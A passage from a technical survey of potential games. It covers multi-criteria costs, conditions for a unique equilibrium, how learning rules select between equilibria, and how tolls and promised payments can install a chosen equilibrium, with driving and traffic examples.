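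Other games lose their pure equilibrium altogether. Suppose two players each choose between the same two actions and share two costs. The first cost is 0 when their actions match and 1 when they differ, and the second is the reverse. Each cost is the same for both players, so it is its own exact potential. But if player 1 cares only about the first cost and player 2 cares only about the second, player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ, which makes the game matching pennies, and that has no pure equilibrium.

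The weights don't have to be so extreme. If player 1 weights the two costs 0.51 and 0.49 and player 2 weights them 0.49 and 0.51, player 1 still prefers to match and player 2 still prefers to differ. Showing that each cost has a potential therefore doesn't prove that the cars have a pure equilibrium, because that also depends on whether their manufacturers chose the same trade-offs.

Players' weights can differ in scale without changing the game's pure equilibria. If player 1 uses weights of 1 and 3 and player 2 uses 2 and 6, player 2's cost changes are twice as large as they would be with player 1's weights. The game then has a weighted potential, and its pure equilibria are the same as if both players used weights of 1 and 3.

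### Zero-sum costs

In a race, one car's gain in position is the other's loss. Let player 1's cost be c(i, j) in row i and column j, and let player 2's cost be −c(i, j). The difference between the two tables is −2c(i, j), so the four-cycle condition requires

c(i, j) − c(i′, j) − c(i, j′) + c(i′, j′) = 0.

Setting i′ and j′ to the first row and first column gives

c(i, j) = c(i, 1) + [c(1, j) − c(1, 1)].

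The first term depends only on the row and the bracket only on the column, so a zero-sum cost can have an exact potential only if it is the sum of a row term f(i) and a column term g(j). Every such cost has the exact potential f(i) − g(j). *Multicriteria games and potentials* (Patrone, Pusillo and Tijs, 2007) proves the same result for players with two costs each.

This is a severe restriction, because if the cost splits, each player's best action does not depend on what the other does. The gap between two cars splits if each car's progress depends only on its own trajectory, but not if one car can block the other. If the leader chooses which side of the track to guard and the follower chooses which side to pass on, they are playing matching pennies.

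When a zero-sum cost that cannot be split into a separate term for each player's action is added to costs that have exact potentials, the total has no exact potential if both players give the added cost the same positive weight. If the total had one, subtracting the other costs' potentials would leave a potential for the zero-sum cost, which has none. A pure equilibrium may still exist, but an exact potential can no longer be used to prove it.

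### Own costs and symmetric pairwise costs

Designers of driving models can avoid these problems by choosing a form of cost that always has a potential. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations*, use a form they credit to a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues. Vehicle i's cost is

cᵢ = α Sᵢ(aᵢ) + β Σⱼ Vᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ),

where the sum runs over all other vehicles j. Sᵢ is a cost that depends only on the vehicle's own plan, such as its deviation from a desired speed. Vᵢⱼ is a cost that two vehicles create together, such as a penalty for coming close to each other, and it must be the same for both, so Vᵢⱼ = Vⱼᵢ. The potential is α times the sum of all own costs plus β times the sum of the pairwise costs, with each pair counted once. When vehicle i changes its plan, only Sᵢ and the pairs that include i change, and they change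 the potential by the same amount as they change cᵢ.

Liu and Liu simulate five vehicles at an intersection. Each vehicle plans its acceleration over ten steps of 0.24 seconds. Each vehicle's own cost is its squared relative deviation from a reference speed, and the pairwise cost is roughly one over the squared distance between two vehicles. At every step, a computer searches for the joint plan that minimizes the potential, and the vehicles carry out the first part of it. To save time, the computer starts from the previous plan and makes only a few corrections. With two or three corrections, the plans were close to those of a slower global search while the vehicles were far apart, but the errors grew in the middle of the intersection, where the game changes fastest between steps.

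The careful/fast table also has this form. A car's own cost is 1 if it is careful and −2 if it is fast, and the pairwise cost is 0 if both cars are careful, 2 if one is fast and 4 if both are. With α and β equal to 1, these costs add up to the original table. So a game of this form can be a prisoner's dilemma, even though it always has a pure equilibrium.

The designer can make the potential match the total cost by doubling β. The total cost counts each pairwise cost twice, because both vehicles bear it, but the potential counts it once. With β doubled, the new potential equals the original total cost, so minimizing one minimizes the other. In the careful/fast game, doubling the pairwise costs changes player 1's costs to 1 and 5 for being careful and 2 and 6 for being fast. Careful is now the best reply to both actions, and careful/careful is the only equilibrium.

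Cautious and hasty drivers can weigh speed against a single pairwise penalty differently and still share a potential in this model. If vehicle i has its own positive weights αᵢ and βᵢ, dividing its cost by βᵢ gives the pairwise costs a weight of 1 for every vehicle, so the game has a weighted potential. The matching-pennies problem can return when two different costs link the vehicles and drivers disagree about which matters more.

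Symmetry is also necessary in general. If one vehicle tries to stay close to another that tries to get away, their pairwise costs have opposite signs and the pair may have no pure equilibrium.

### A separate potential for each cost

So far, players have combined their costs before anyone looked for an equilibrium, but mathematicians also developed potentials for players who keep their costs separate. *Potential games and interactive decisions with multiple criteria*, Voorneveld's doctoral thesis (1999), covers potential games in one part and players with several objectives in the other. Patrone and colleagues joined the two subjects by defining a vector potential, in which each component is an exact potential for one cost.

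As in Ismaili's later theorem, such a potential guarantees that a finite game has a pure Pareto-Nash equilibrium. Any outcome that minimizes the sum of the potential's components is one. If a player could lower one of its costs there without raising another, the same move would lower the sum further, which is impossible. An infinite game may have no lowest sum. In their counterexample, restated in costs, each player picks a number strictly between 0 and 1, and picking a larger number lowers both of its costs. A larger number is always available, so the game has only approximate equilibria.

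The theorem does not guarantee a stable outcome for players whose weights differ. In the game with one cost for matching and one for differing, every outcome has a cost vector of (0, 1) or (1, 0), so all four outcomes are Pareto-Nash equilibria. But if the players weight the two costs in opposite ways, one of them gains by switching at every outcome. The proof finds an equilibrium for one common set of weights, which may not be the weights the players actually have.

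*Ideal equilibria in noncooperative multicriteria games* (Voorneveld, Grahn and Dufwenberg, 2000) looks for outcomes that are stable whatever importance players give to each of their costs. At such an "ideal" equilibrium, each player's action minimizes all of its costs at once, given what the others do. The paper notes that an ideal equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist. The careful/fast game has no pure one, because fast/fast is the only equilibrium when players count only progress, while every outcome except fast/fast is an equilibrium when they count only risk.

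*Vector Games with Potential Function* (Pusillo, 2017) extends the looser kinds of potential to games with several costs. In one example, two firms decide whether to advertise on panels made by a polluting factory. If neither advertises, each gains 3 in sales and there is no pollution. If both do, each gains only 1 in sales, and the environmental losses are 2 for one firm and 1 for the other. The game has a generalised potential for sales and pollution, but mutual advertising is still a Pareto-Nash equilibrium because a firm that stops alone loses sales. Both firms would do better on both objectives if neither advertised.

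### Which equilibria the potentials select

If a game has many Pareto-Nash equilibria, a designer could consider only the outcomes that are undominated on the potentials. Lampariello, Sagratella and Sasso (2025), in *Cooperative vs Noncooperative Scenarios in Multi-Objective Potential games*, study this selection for players who choose from continuous ranges. They allow each cost j to have a weighted potential Pⱼ, so when player i alone changes its choice, its cost j changes by wᵢⱼ times the change in Pⱼ. An outcome that minimizes π₁P₁ + π₂P₂ + …, with positive weights πⱼ, is an equilibrium if each player i gives cost j a weight of πⱼ/wᵢⱼ. Players' weights can therefore differ, but only in a way that offsets the differences in wᵢⱼ.

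Every outcome selected this way is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, but some equilibria are never selected. In their example, two players choose numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. Player i's two costs are xᵢ + q and −xᵢ + q, where q = ¼(x₂ − x₁ + 1)² is the same for both players. Each player can lower one of its costs only by raising the other, so every point in the square of possible choices is an equilibrium. The potentials are x₁ + x₂ + q and −x₁ − x₂ + q, and the only outcomes selected are those on two edges of the square, where x₂ = 0 or x₁ = 1.

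The selection removes some bad equilibria here. At (0, 1), player 1's costs are (1, 1) and player 2's are (2, 0). At (1, 0), which the potentials select, the costs are (1, −1) and (0, 0), so each player does better on one cost and no worse on the other. The selection is less helpful in the careful/fast game. The potentials are (3, 0) when both players are careful and (2, 0) when only one is, so they rule out careful/careful and keep fast/fast.

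Lampariello and colleagues also identify games in which the selected outcomes are efficient for the group, meaning that no other outcome is at least as good on every cost of every player and better on one. This holds when each cost either depends only on the player's own choice or is shared by all players up to a scale factor. However, the weights that make such an outcome the best choice for a cooperating group differ from those that make it an equilibrium, a difference the paper calls the cooperation gap.

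In the pairwise version of the careful/fast game, each car's own cost is −2 and the shared cost is 4 at fast/fast. At careful/careful, the own cost is 1 and the shared cost is 0. Fast/fast is undominated when all the costs are kept separate, because it is better on own costs. But it would be the best joint choice only if the cars weighted their own costs at least a third more, relative to the shared cost, than they do. With their actual weights, both prefer careful/careful. Proving that an outcome is efficient across separate costs therefore does not rule out a prisoner's dilemma either.

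The gap closes when every cost is shared. Lampariello and colleagues give the example of investors who choose portfolios from the same assets. The investors' combined trades determine the total transaction cost and the total bonus for sustainable investments, and each investor gets a share in proportion to its budget. Expected return and variance depend only on the investor's own portfolio. If these two are treated as limits that each portfolio must meet, investors minimize only the shared costs. The selected outcome is then both an equilibrium and a cooperative optimum, with the same preferences in both cases. If investors instead minimize expected loss as a separate cost, the gap returns.

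The potentials usually leave several outcomes to choose from. Lampariello, Sagratella and Sasso's companion paper, *Multi-Objective Potential Games via Hypervolume Maximization*, chooses one by maximizing the product of all the potentials' improvements over a reference outcome. This is much easier to compute than an equilibrium in which each player maximizes the product of its own improvements, but it shifts the reference values that players measure their improvements against.

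In the example with two numbers, let the reference be (0, 1). The method selects (1, 0), where player 1's costs change from (1, 1) to (1, −1). Its first cost does not improve, so the product of its true improvements is zero. The outcome is optimal for player 1 only if it measures improvements from (2, 0) instead of (1, 1). This shift in the starting point comes from the change in the other player's own costs, and it disappears when every player's costs are scaled copies of the potentials.

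## 1993 to 2022: when the equilibrium is unique and which one learners reach

An exact potential guarantees at least one pure equilibrium, but a designer also wants to know which one the agents will reach. This is easiest to predict when there is only one. If players choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles or accelerations, the shape of the potential can guarantee a unique equilibrium.

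### Bowl-shaped potentials

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and strictly convex if the line runs above the graph everywhere between them. A bowl-shaped function, for example, is strictly convex and has a single lowest point. In *Correlated Equilibrium and Potential Games*, Neyman (1997) proved that a game with a smooth, strictly convex potential has only one equilibrium if each player's range includes its boundary and every point between any two of its points.

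Neyman's result covers correlated equilibria as well as pure and mixed ones. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws an outcome at random and privately tells each player its own part, and no player gains by disobeying. For example, the mediator could be a traffic light in the careful/fast game with a weight of 3 on risk. Half the time it signals player 1 to go fast and player 2 to be careful, and half the time the reverse. Neither player gains by disobeying, since both outcomes are equilibria of that game. Under Neyman's conditions, adding a mediator cannot create a second equilibrium.

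To see why, suppose a mediator sometimes recommends an outcome other than the potential's lowest point. If every player moved a small step from its recommended action towards the lowest point, the potential would fall on average. For a smooth function and a small step, this fall is the sum of the changes the players would cause by moving alone. At least one player could therefore lower the potential by moving alone. This would lower its own cost by the same amount, so it would disobey the mediator.

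This argument fails if the potential has a kink. Suppose two drivers choose delays x and y between 0 and 1, and each has cost x + y + 2|x − y|. This cost is convex and lowest when both delays are 0. But if both delays are 1, a driver who cuts only its own delay by d reduces x + y by d and increases the mismatch term by 2d. Its cost rises by d, so neither driver changes its delay.

### Conflicting goals

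In *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks*, Gentil and Bhaya (2026) study rival players who try to steer opinions in a social network. Each player chooses how hard to push so as to minimize the squared distance between the resulting opinions and its goal, plus a penalty on the square of its push. The penalties make the potential strictly convex, and the goals appear only in its linear terms, so changing the goals can move the potential's minimum but cannot create a second one.

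A unique equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. Suppose two campaigns try to move one person, whose opinion starts at 0, by choosing pushes u₁ and u₂ between −5 and 5. The new opinion is u₁ + u₂. Each campaign's loss is the squared distance between that opinion and the one it wants, plus half the square of its own push. If both want an opinion of 1, each pushes by 0.4 at equilibrium and has a loss of 0.12. If one wants 1 and the other −1, they push by 2 and −2, the opinion stays at 0, and each has a loss of 3. If neither pushed, the opinion would also stay at 0, but each would have a loss of only 1.

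*The Battling Influencers Game* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar contest without a penalty for effort. Several influencers send messages, and a receiver forms a weighted sum of them. Each influencer tries to minimize the squared distance between this sum and its own target. The potential is convex but may be flat in some directions. If two outcomes minimize it, so does every outcome on the line between them, so the game has either one pure equilibrium or infinitely many.

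For example, suppose two influencers each choose a number from 0 to 6, the receiver takes the average, and each influencer wants that average to match its own target. If one target is below 3 and the other above it, the only equilibrium is (0, 6), which leaves the receiver at 3. If the targets are 1 and 2, the only equilibrium is (0, 4), which leaves the receiver at 2, the second influencer's target. Wu and colleagues prove that when all targets differ, at most one influencer sends anything other than the most extreme messages available. They suggest that people who supply data for aligning AI systems with human values could have the same incentive to exaggerate.

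With two-dimensional messages, there can be infinitely many equilibria. Suppose one influencer wants to pull the receiver left, the other wants to pull it right, and both want its height to be zero. In equilibrium, they push as far as they can in opposite directions, and their messages can have any two heights that cancel out. These equilibria all leave the receiver in the same place and give each influencer the same payoff. But the influencers still have to agree on one, because heights from two different equilibria do not cancel out.

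### Committing before the draw

Neyman's theorem does not cover coarse correlated equilibria, in which each player decides whether to follow the mediator before hearing its recommendation. *Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (2014) identifies two-player games in which these equilibria can be strictly better for the players than the Nash equilibrium. In the same games, the shape of the potential prevents correlated equilibria from improving on the Nash equilibrium.

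For example, a mediator could toss a coin and recommend that the two campaigns with opposite goals push by either 1.37 and −1.37 or −0.37 and 0.37. The opinion then stays at 0, and each campaign's average cost is 1.5, half its cost in the ordinary equilibrium. If a campaign opts out before the toss, its best choice is to push by 1 in its preferred direction. Its average cost is then also 1.5, so it gains nothing by opting out. But once told to push the wrong way, it would want to disobey.

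No-regret learning alone guarantees only that players' average behaviour approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, so a strictly convex potential does not prove that all no-regret learners end up at the unique equilibrium. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) characterizes the games in which even the coarse correlated equilibrium is unique.

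### Finite tables

Racing planners often choose from a finite list of trajectories, which can create equilibria that a continuous range does not have. Suppose two players choose x and y, and each has a cost of (x − y)² + (x + y)²/10. If they can choose any number from 0 to 1, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. If they can choose only 0 or 1, both choosing 1 is also an equilibrium, because each then has a cost of 0.4 and switching alone would raise it to 1.1. They can no longer move down to 0 in small steps.

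In a finite potential game, an outcome is a pure equilibrium if no single player can lower the potential by changing their own action, even if another outcome has a lower potential.

Suppose two cars meet on an unmarked road and each keeps left or right. If they choose different sides, each incurs a cost of 6. Player 1 incurs an extra cost of 4 for keeping right, and player 2 incurs an extra cost of 2 for keeping left. Let a be player 1's side and b be player 2's, with +1 for left and −1 for right. The game then has the potential 4 − 2a + b − 3ab.

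| | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Potential | Long-run share, noise 1 | Long-run share, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both left** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 87% | 98% |
| **Both right** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 12% | 2% |
| **Player 1 left, player 2 right** | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2% | under 0.1% |
| **Player 1 right, player 2 left** | 10 | 8 | 10 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria and jointly Pareto optimal. Players who take turns making best replies stay at whichever one they reach first.

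### Noisy best replies

Occasional mistakes can move players from one equilibrium to another. In 1993, Lawrence Blume and Peyton Young each studied which equilibria persist under such mistakes. One model of these mistakes is log-linear learning, which later work credits to Blume's *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (1993). In each round, one randomly chosen player revises its action, picking each option with probability proportional to exp(−cost/noise), given the others' current actions. The player almost always makes a best reply when the noise is low, and chooses almost uniformly at random when it is high.

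In a potential game, the long-run probability of each outcome is proportional to exp(−potential/noise), which gives the shares in the table. When one player chooses between two actions, the odds depend on how much the player's cost differs between them, and this difference equals the difference in the potential. At these probabilities, moves between any two neighbouring outcomes are therefore equally frequent in both directions, and the shares stay constant.

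The easiest way out of right/right is for player 1 to switch, which raises the potential by 2. The easiest way out of left/left is for player 2 to switch, which raises it by 4. The second mistake is rarer, so the players spend more time at left/left. As the noise approaches zero, the share of time they spend there approaches 100%.

But lower noise also makes players slower to leave the wrong equilibrium. If they start at right/right, the first departure takes about 17 rounds on average at noise 1, 111 rounds at noise 0.5 and 44,000 rounds at noise 0.2. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024) use the same left/right game, stated in payoffs, as an example in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*. They give the first bound for general potential games on how long log-linear learning takes to bring the expected potential close to its optimum. The bound grows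 exponentially with the number of players, which they show is unavoidable without further assumptions.

Maddux and colleagues call the equilibrium with the best potential "efficient", but this is accurate only if the potential reflects the players' joint interests. In the original careful/fast game, players with a noise level of 1 are at fast/fast 53% of the time and at careful/careful 7%. With less noise, they are at fast/fast more often, even though both would be better off at careful/careful.

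### Small doubts about costs

The outcome with the lowest potential can also persist when there is a small chance that some players' costs differ from the table. Ui (1998), in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games* (published in print in 2001), considers situations in which, with probability 1 − ε, all players have the costs in the table and know their own. Otherwise, at least one player has an action that is best whatever the others do, and takes it. For example, a driver's broken steering might make keeping right the only sensible choice.

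Ui proved that if a single outcome minimizes the potential, the uncertain game has an equilibrium in which players choose that outcome with probability close to 1 when ε, the chance of different costs, is small. In the left/right game, players in this equilibrium choose left/left with probability at least 1 − 5ε, or at least 95% when ε is 1%.

The proof averages the potential over all possible situations. Any change of strategy that lowers the expected cost of a player with the usual costs also lowers this average, so minimizing it, with the committed players' actions fixed, gives an equilibrium. If everyone who is not committed keeps left, the average is at most 10ε, because the highest potential in the table is 10. If the players reach left/left with probability q, the average is at least 2(1 − q), because every other outcome has a potential of at least 2. At the minimum, 2(1 − q) therefore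 cannot exceed 10ε, so q is at least 1 − 5ε.

Ui cites earlier work by Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris showing that even a game's only equilibrium may not be robust to this kind of uncertainty. Ui's theorem shows only that some equilibrium of the uncertain game stays close to the potential's minimum. It does not show that players will reach that equilibrium, or that no other equilibrium is robust.

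According to *Strong Robustness to Incomplete Information and the Uniqueness of a Correlated Equilibrium* (Einy, Haimanko and Lagziel, 2019), all equilibria of the uncertain game stay close to a given equilibrium exactly when that equilibrium is the original game's only correlated equilibrium. Neyman's conditions provide this uniqueness, but the left/right game lacks it because right/right is also an equilibrium.

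Ui's result assumes that players usually have exactly the costs in the table, but a designer's estimates may be slightly wrong every time. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi allow for costs that are only close to those in the table in *Strict robustness to incomplete information* (2023). They prove a similar result for a broader kind of potential, under conditions that cover games in which a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others.

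### Long paths to an equilibrium

Improvement paths in a finite potential game always end, but they may be very long. With 30 players and two actions each, Monderer and Shapley's argument shows only that a path ends within about a billion steps.

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, showed that improvement paths in congestion games can be exponentially long. They also proved that finding any pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in a large class of searches for a solution that no small change improves. No such method is known. But if the players travel through a network and all have the same start and destination, a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time.

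These results concern games with many players and a compact description, such as a list of roads and their costs. For two cars with ten trajectories each, a computer can check all 100 pairs of trajectories.

### Simultaneous learners can overshoot

Players who all adjust at once may not converge, even in a small game with a convex potential. In Gentil and Bhaya's game, with the network's opinions held fixed, best replies always converge if players take turns. If players reply simultaneously, convergence is guaranteed only when there are two of them.

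Suppose three campaigns all want to move the person's opinion from 0 to 1, with the same costs as before. In equilibrium, each pushes by about 0.29. If they start without pushing and then reply simultaneously, each pushes by 0.67, then −0.22, 0.96, −0.62 and 1.49. The swings grow until all three jump between 5 and −5, even though they have the same goal.

Learning rules that change probabilities gradually can have the same problem. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, study a widely used rule in which each player multiplies each action's probability by a factor that is smaller for more costly actions, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For an action with expected cost C and a step size ε, the factor is 1 − εC in the linear version and (1 − ε)^C in the exponential version. Both versions have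 the no-regret property if the step size shrinks over time, but here it stays constant.

In their simplest game, two drivers choose between two identical roads, each of which costs a driver 0.5 alone and 1 if shared. Suppose both drivers start with a 60% chance of taking the first road and use the exponential version with a step size of almost 1. The first road is then slightly more costly on average, so both shift away from it, and the second road becomes more costly. Their chance of taking the first road goes from 60% to 36%, then 70%, 24% and 81%, and eventually alternates between about 86% and 14%. If the roads have different cost functions, the exponential version can produce cycles of any length, and from some starting points it never settles into a cycle.

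The linear version avoids this. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that it lowers the expected potential at every step until play stops changing, and that it converges to an equilibrium in every congestion game if all actions start with positive probability. The players may use different step sizes, provided the factors stay positive.

However, that equilibrium need not be pure. Two drivers who both start with a 60% chance of taking a particular road move almost immediately to 50% and stay there. They then share a road half the time, and their average cost is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for drivers who always take different roads. Because they start with the same probabilities and update them in the same way, their probabilities stay equal and they never settle on different roads.

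### Learners in the stag hunt

Learners that settle on a pure equilibrium may still reach the worse one. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022) use a version of this game in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The following table shows their version converted to costs.

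| | Player 2 stag | Player 2 hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stag** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 hare** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

Stag/stag and hare/hare are both equilibria, and stag/stag is better for both players. But hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner does so more than two thirds of the time, and a learner usually starts by choosing almost at random. Against a partner who hunts stag half the time, hunting stag costs 2 on average and hunting hare costs 1.5, so the learner shifts towards hare. This makes stag even less attractive to the learner's partner.

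The exact potential is also lowest at the worse equilibrium, hare/hare, where it is 0. It is 1 at stag/stag and 2 when the hunters differ. Best replies with little noise therefore lead to hare/hare, and Ui's theorem applies to it too.

Christianos and colleagues trained agents on all 21 structurally different two-player, two-action games in which both players like the same outcome best. Two standard methods, MAA2C and IQL, did not consistently reach the best equilibrium in three of these games, all of which resemble the stag hunt. Fifteen of the 21 games have only one equilibrium, so these three are half of the six games with more than one.

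In the Climbing game, two players each choose among three actions and always get the same payoff, so the potential is lowest at the best outcome. MAA2C and MAPPO, another standard method, still settled on a worse outcome. The action needed for the best outcome leads to a heavy penalty if the partner chooses wrongly, so it looks bad while the partner is still exploring.

Their own algorithm, Pareto Actor-Critic, evaluates each action as if the partner will respond in the way best for the learner. In the stag hunt, it therefore assigns stag a cost of 0 and hare a cost of 1, whatever the partner currently does. The algorithm reached the best equilibrium in all 21 games. It relies on the players agreeing about which outcome is best, and they don't agree in the left/right game. The amount of computation it needs also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

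Later successes depend partly on the payoffs. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), three learning methods reached stag/stag in all 30 runs, while the others did so inconsistently. In that game, each player gets 5 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. The two equilibria therefore have equal potentials, and stag is the better choice when the partner hunts it more than half the time. Random starting behavior favors neither action, which makes this an easier test than the 2022 table.

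A designer can also change the outcome by choosing a different learning rule. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) tests two rules in a two-stage stag hunt, where both hunters must choose stag twice to catch it. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates each, log-linear learning concentrated on hare, while a rule developed by Jason Marden and colleagues concentrated on stag. Under the second rule, an agent usually keeps its action while in a state labelled "content" and picks at random while "discontent". A high payoff makes it more likely to become content.

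Marden's rule favors the outcome with the highest total payoff, whether or not it is an equilibrium. In the careful/fast game it would favor careful/careful, but only if both cars keep following the rule even when speeding up would give them a higher payoff. Zhang and colleagues also describe a rule that selects the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Their guarantees hold only in the long run, with no bound on how long that takes, and agents must observe one another's actions.

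Reaching the better equilibrium can also make agents more vulnerable to an unreliable partner. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the least risk-averse learners in a multi-step stag hunt earned a combined return of about 60, compared with about 20 for the most risk-averse, who settled on hare. When the experimenters perturbed the partner's behaviour, the stag hunters' returns dropped sharply, while the hare hunters kept most of theirs.

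## 2002 to 2024: changing costs to install a chosen equilibrium

A different learning rule can lead agents from one equilibrium to another, but it does not help when the only equilibrium is bad and the agents keep minimizing their own costs. In that case, the designer has to change the costs.

Two ratios measure how much there is to gain. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost of any outcome. The price of stability uses the total cost of the best equilibrium instead. In the careful/fast table, the only equilibrium costs 4 in total and careful/careful costs 2, so both ratios are 2. For the three cars that choose between the narrow road and the bypass, both are 18/15, or 1.2.

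### What a potential guarantees

In some games, a potential limits the price of stability. Suppose each road costs every user ax + b when x cars use it, where a and b are nonnegative. The total cost on that road is ax² + bx, and the road adds ax(x + 1)/2 + bx to Rosenthal's function. The function is therefore always between half the total cost and the total cost. The outcome that minimizes the function is an equilibrium, and its total cost is at most twice that minimum. The minimum is no higher than the lowest possible total cost, because the function never exceeds the total cost. The price of stability is therefore at most 2.

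The price of anarchy in these games is at most 5/2. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, restate the inequality behind this bound. Let C be the total cost at some outcome and C\* the lowest possible total. If each player considers switching alone to its part in the best outcome, the costs they would face add up to at most (5/3)C\* + (1/3)C. At an equilibrium no player gains by switching, so C is at most this sum, which gives C ≤ (5/2)C\*.

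Piliouras and colleagues also argue that the ratio is a poor guide to behaviour. Adding 10 to every entry of the careful/fast table changes nobody's choices, but it lowers the ratio from 2 to 24/22, or about 1.09. The 5/2 bound also requires that b is not negative. If a shared machine takes 1 second for the first task and 2 seconds for each later one, the cost is 2x − 1. This is positive for any number of users from one up, but b is −1. With costs like these, Piliouras and colleagues build two-player games in which each player has a cost of 1 at one equilibrium and w at another, where w can be arbitrarily large.

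Their other objection is that the equilibria that make the 5/2 bound tight are unstable, and natural learning dynamics lead to them from almost no starting point. In the game with costs of 1 and w, players who start at random end up, on average, with at most twice the lowest total cost. Neither objection affects Pareto comparisons. Careful/careful is still better for both drivers than fast/fast after 10 is added to every entry.

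### Tolls

Suppose a road authority adds 1.5 to the cost of going fast.

| | Player 2 careful | Player 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 careful** | 1, 1 | 3, 1.5 |
| **Player 1 fast** | 1.5, 3 | 3.5, 3.5 |

Careful now strictly dominates fast, so careful/careful is the only equilibrium and nobody pays the toll. Any toll above 1 has this effect, because going fast saves a driver exactly 1 whatever the other driver does. Raising the weight on collision risk to 3 did not have this effect, because a car that speeds past a careful one runs no risk, so the higher weight did not raise its cost.

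To set this toll, the authority must know how much drivers save by going fast. If it doesn't know, it can charge drivers for the harm they do to others. A car that speeds up adds 2 to the other car's cost. With a toll of 2, the game has a potential of 2 when both cars are careful, 3 when one is fast and 4 when both are fast. These are the original total costs, so a driver who lowers its own cost now lowers the total too.

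Sandholm (2002), in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, applied this principle to a road network. The planner knows how traffic affects delay on each street and can count the cars there. But it does not know how much each driver values the trip, and it cannot track individual drivers. Assigning routes would fail because a driver told to take a longer route could take a shorter one unnoticed.

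Instead, the planner charges everyone on a street a toll of u·c′(u), where u is the amount of traffic, c(u) is the delay and c′(u) is the rate at which the delay grows with traffic. A driver's full cost is then c(u) + u·c′(u), the rate at which the street's total delay, u·c(u), grows with traffic. The tolled game therefore has a potential equal to the total delay on all streets. If the full cost of every street rises with traffic, Sandholm proves that the traffic pattern with the lowest total delay is the only equilibrium. Drivers reach it from any starting point if they keep adjusting until they are in equilibrium and, on the whole, move towards routes with a lower full cost. When drivers can also stay at home, the tolls lead them to do so when that is efficient.

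In a continuous version of the narrow road and bypass example, 3 units of traffic replace the three separate cars. The delay is 2u on the narrow road, where u is the amount of traffic using it, and 7 on the bypass. Without a toll, everyone takes the narrow road and is delayed by 6. A toll of 2u raises the narrow road's full cost to 4u, so traffic settles where 4u = 7, at u = 1.75, and total delay falls from 18 to about 14.9. Because the toll adjusts with traffic, the planner doesn't have to forecast demand. If only 1 unit of traffic turns up, the toll settles at 2 and everyone stays on the narrow road, which is again the best outcome.

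Unlike the toll on fast cars, this one raises money in equilibrium. With 3 units of traffic in total, each driver on the narrow road pays a toll of 3.5. Every driver's cost, including any toll, is then 7 instead of 6, so drivers benefit only if the planner returns the revenue. Sandholm shows that when the number of commuters is fixed, tolls on some streets can fund subsidies on others without changing the traffic pattern. Here the planner could charge about 1.46 on the narrow road and pay each bypass user about 2.04. Its net revenue would be zero, and each driver's cost would be about 4.96.

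Sandholm relies on gradual adjustment because tolls that are the same for every driver cannot always make the right choice dominant. If all drivers have the same preferences, a route that is dominant for one is dominant for all, so making a route dominant could never split them between two roads.

Tolls also fail if agents will not trade what they want for a lower cost. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) studies agents that each have a goal, such as never crashing into another robot, and that consider costs only when choosing between outcomes that are equal on that goal. No tax can make such an agent give up a goal it can achieve. Within that limit, taxes that depend on the history of play can achieve more than fixed ones. For example, a designer who wants two robots to take turns in a corridor could tax whichever robot used it last.

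### Promised payments

A designer who cannot charge anyone may still be able to offer rewards. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study this case in *K-Implementation*, developing an idea they first presented in 2003. In their model, an interested party cannot change the rules, forbid actions or impose fines, but players trust its promises to pay. The party assumes only that players avoid dominated actions, where one action dominates another if it never costs more and sometimes costs less.

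Suppose the party wants outcome z, in which player i takes action zᵢ. In costs, the lowest price of making z the only outcome that such players can reach is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₐᵢ [cᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − cᵢ(aᵢ, z₋ᵢ)].

Each term is the most that player i could save by deviating from z while the others keep to it. The party promises player i a payment for choosing zᵢ, and the amount depends on what the others do. For each combination of the others' actions, the payment covers whatever the player could save by choosing something else, plus a little extra for some combination other than z₋ᵢ. Each player i then chooses zᵢ, so the party pays only the amounts promised for z, which add up to k(z).

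At a pure equilibrium z, no player can save anything by changing its strategy alone, so k(z) is zero. The converse also holds, so promises can make an outcome dominant at no cost exactly when it is a pure equilibrium.

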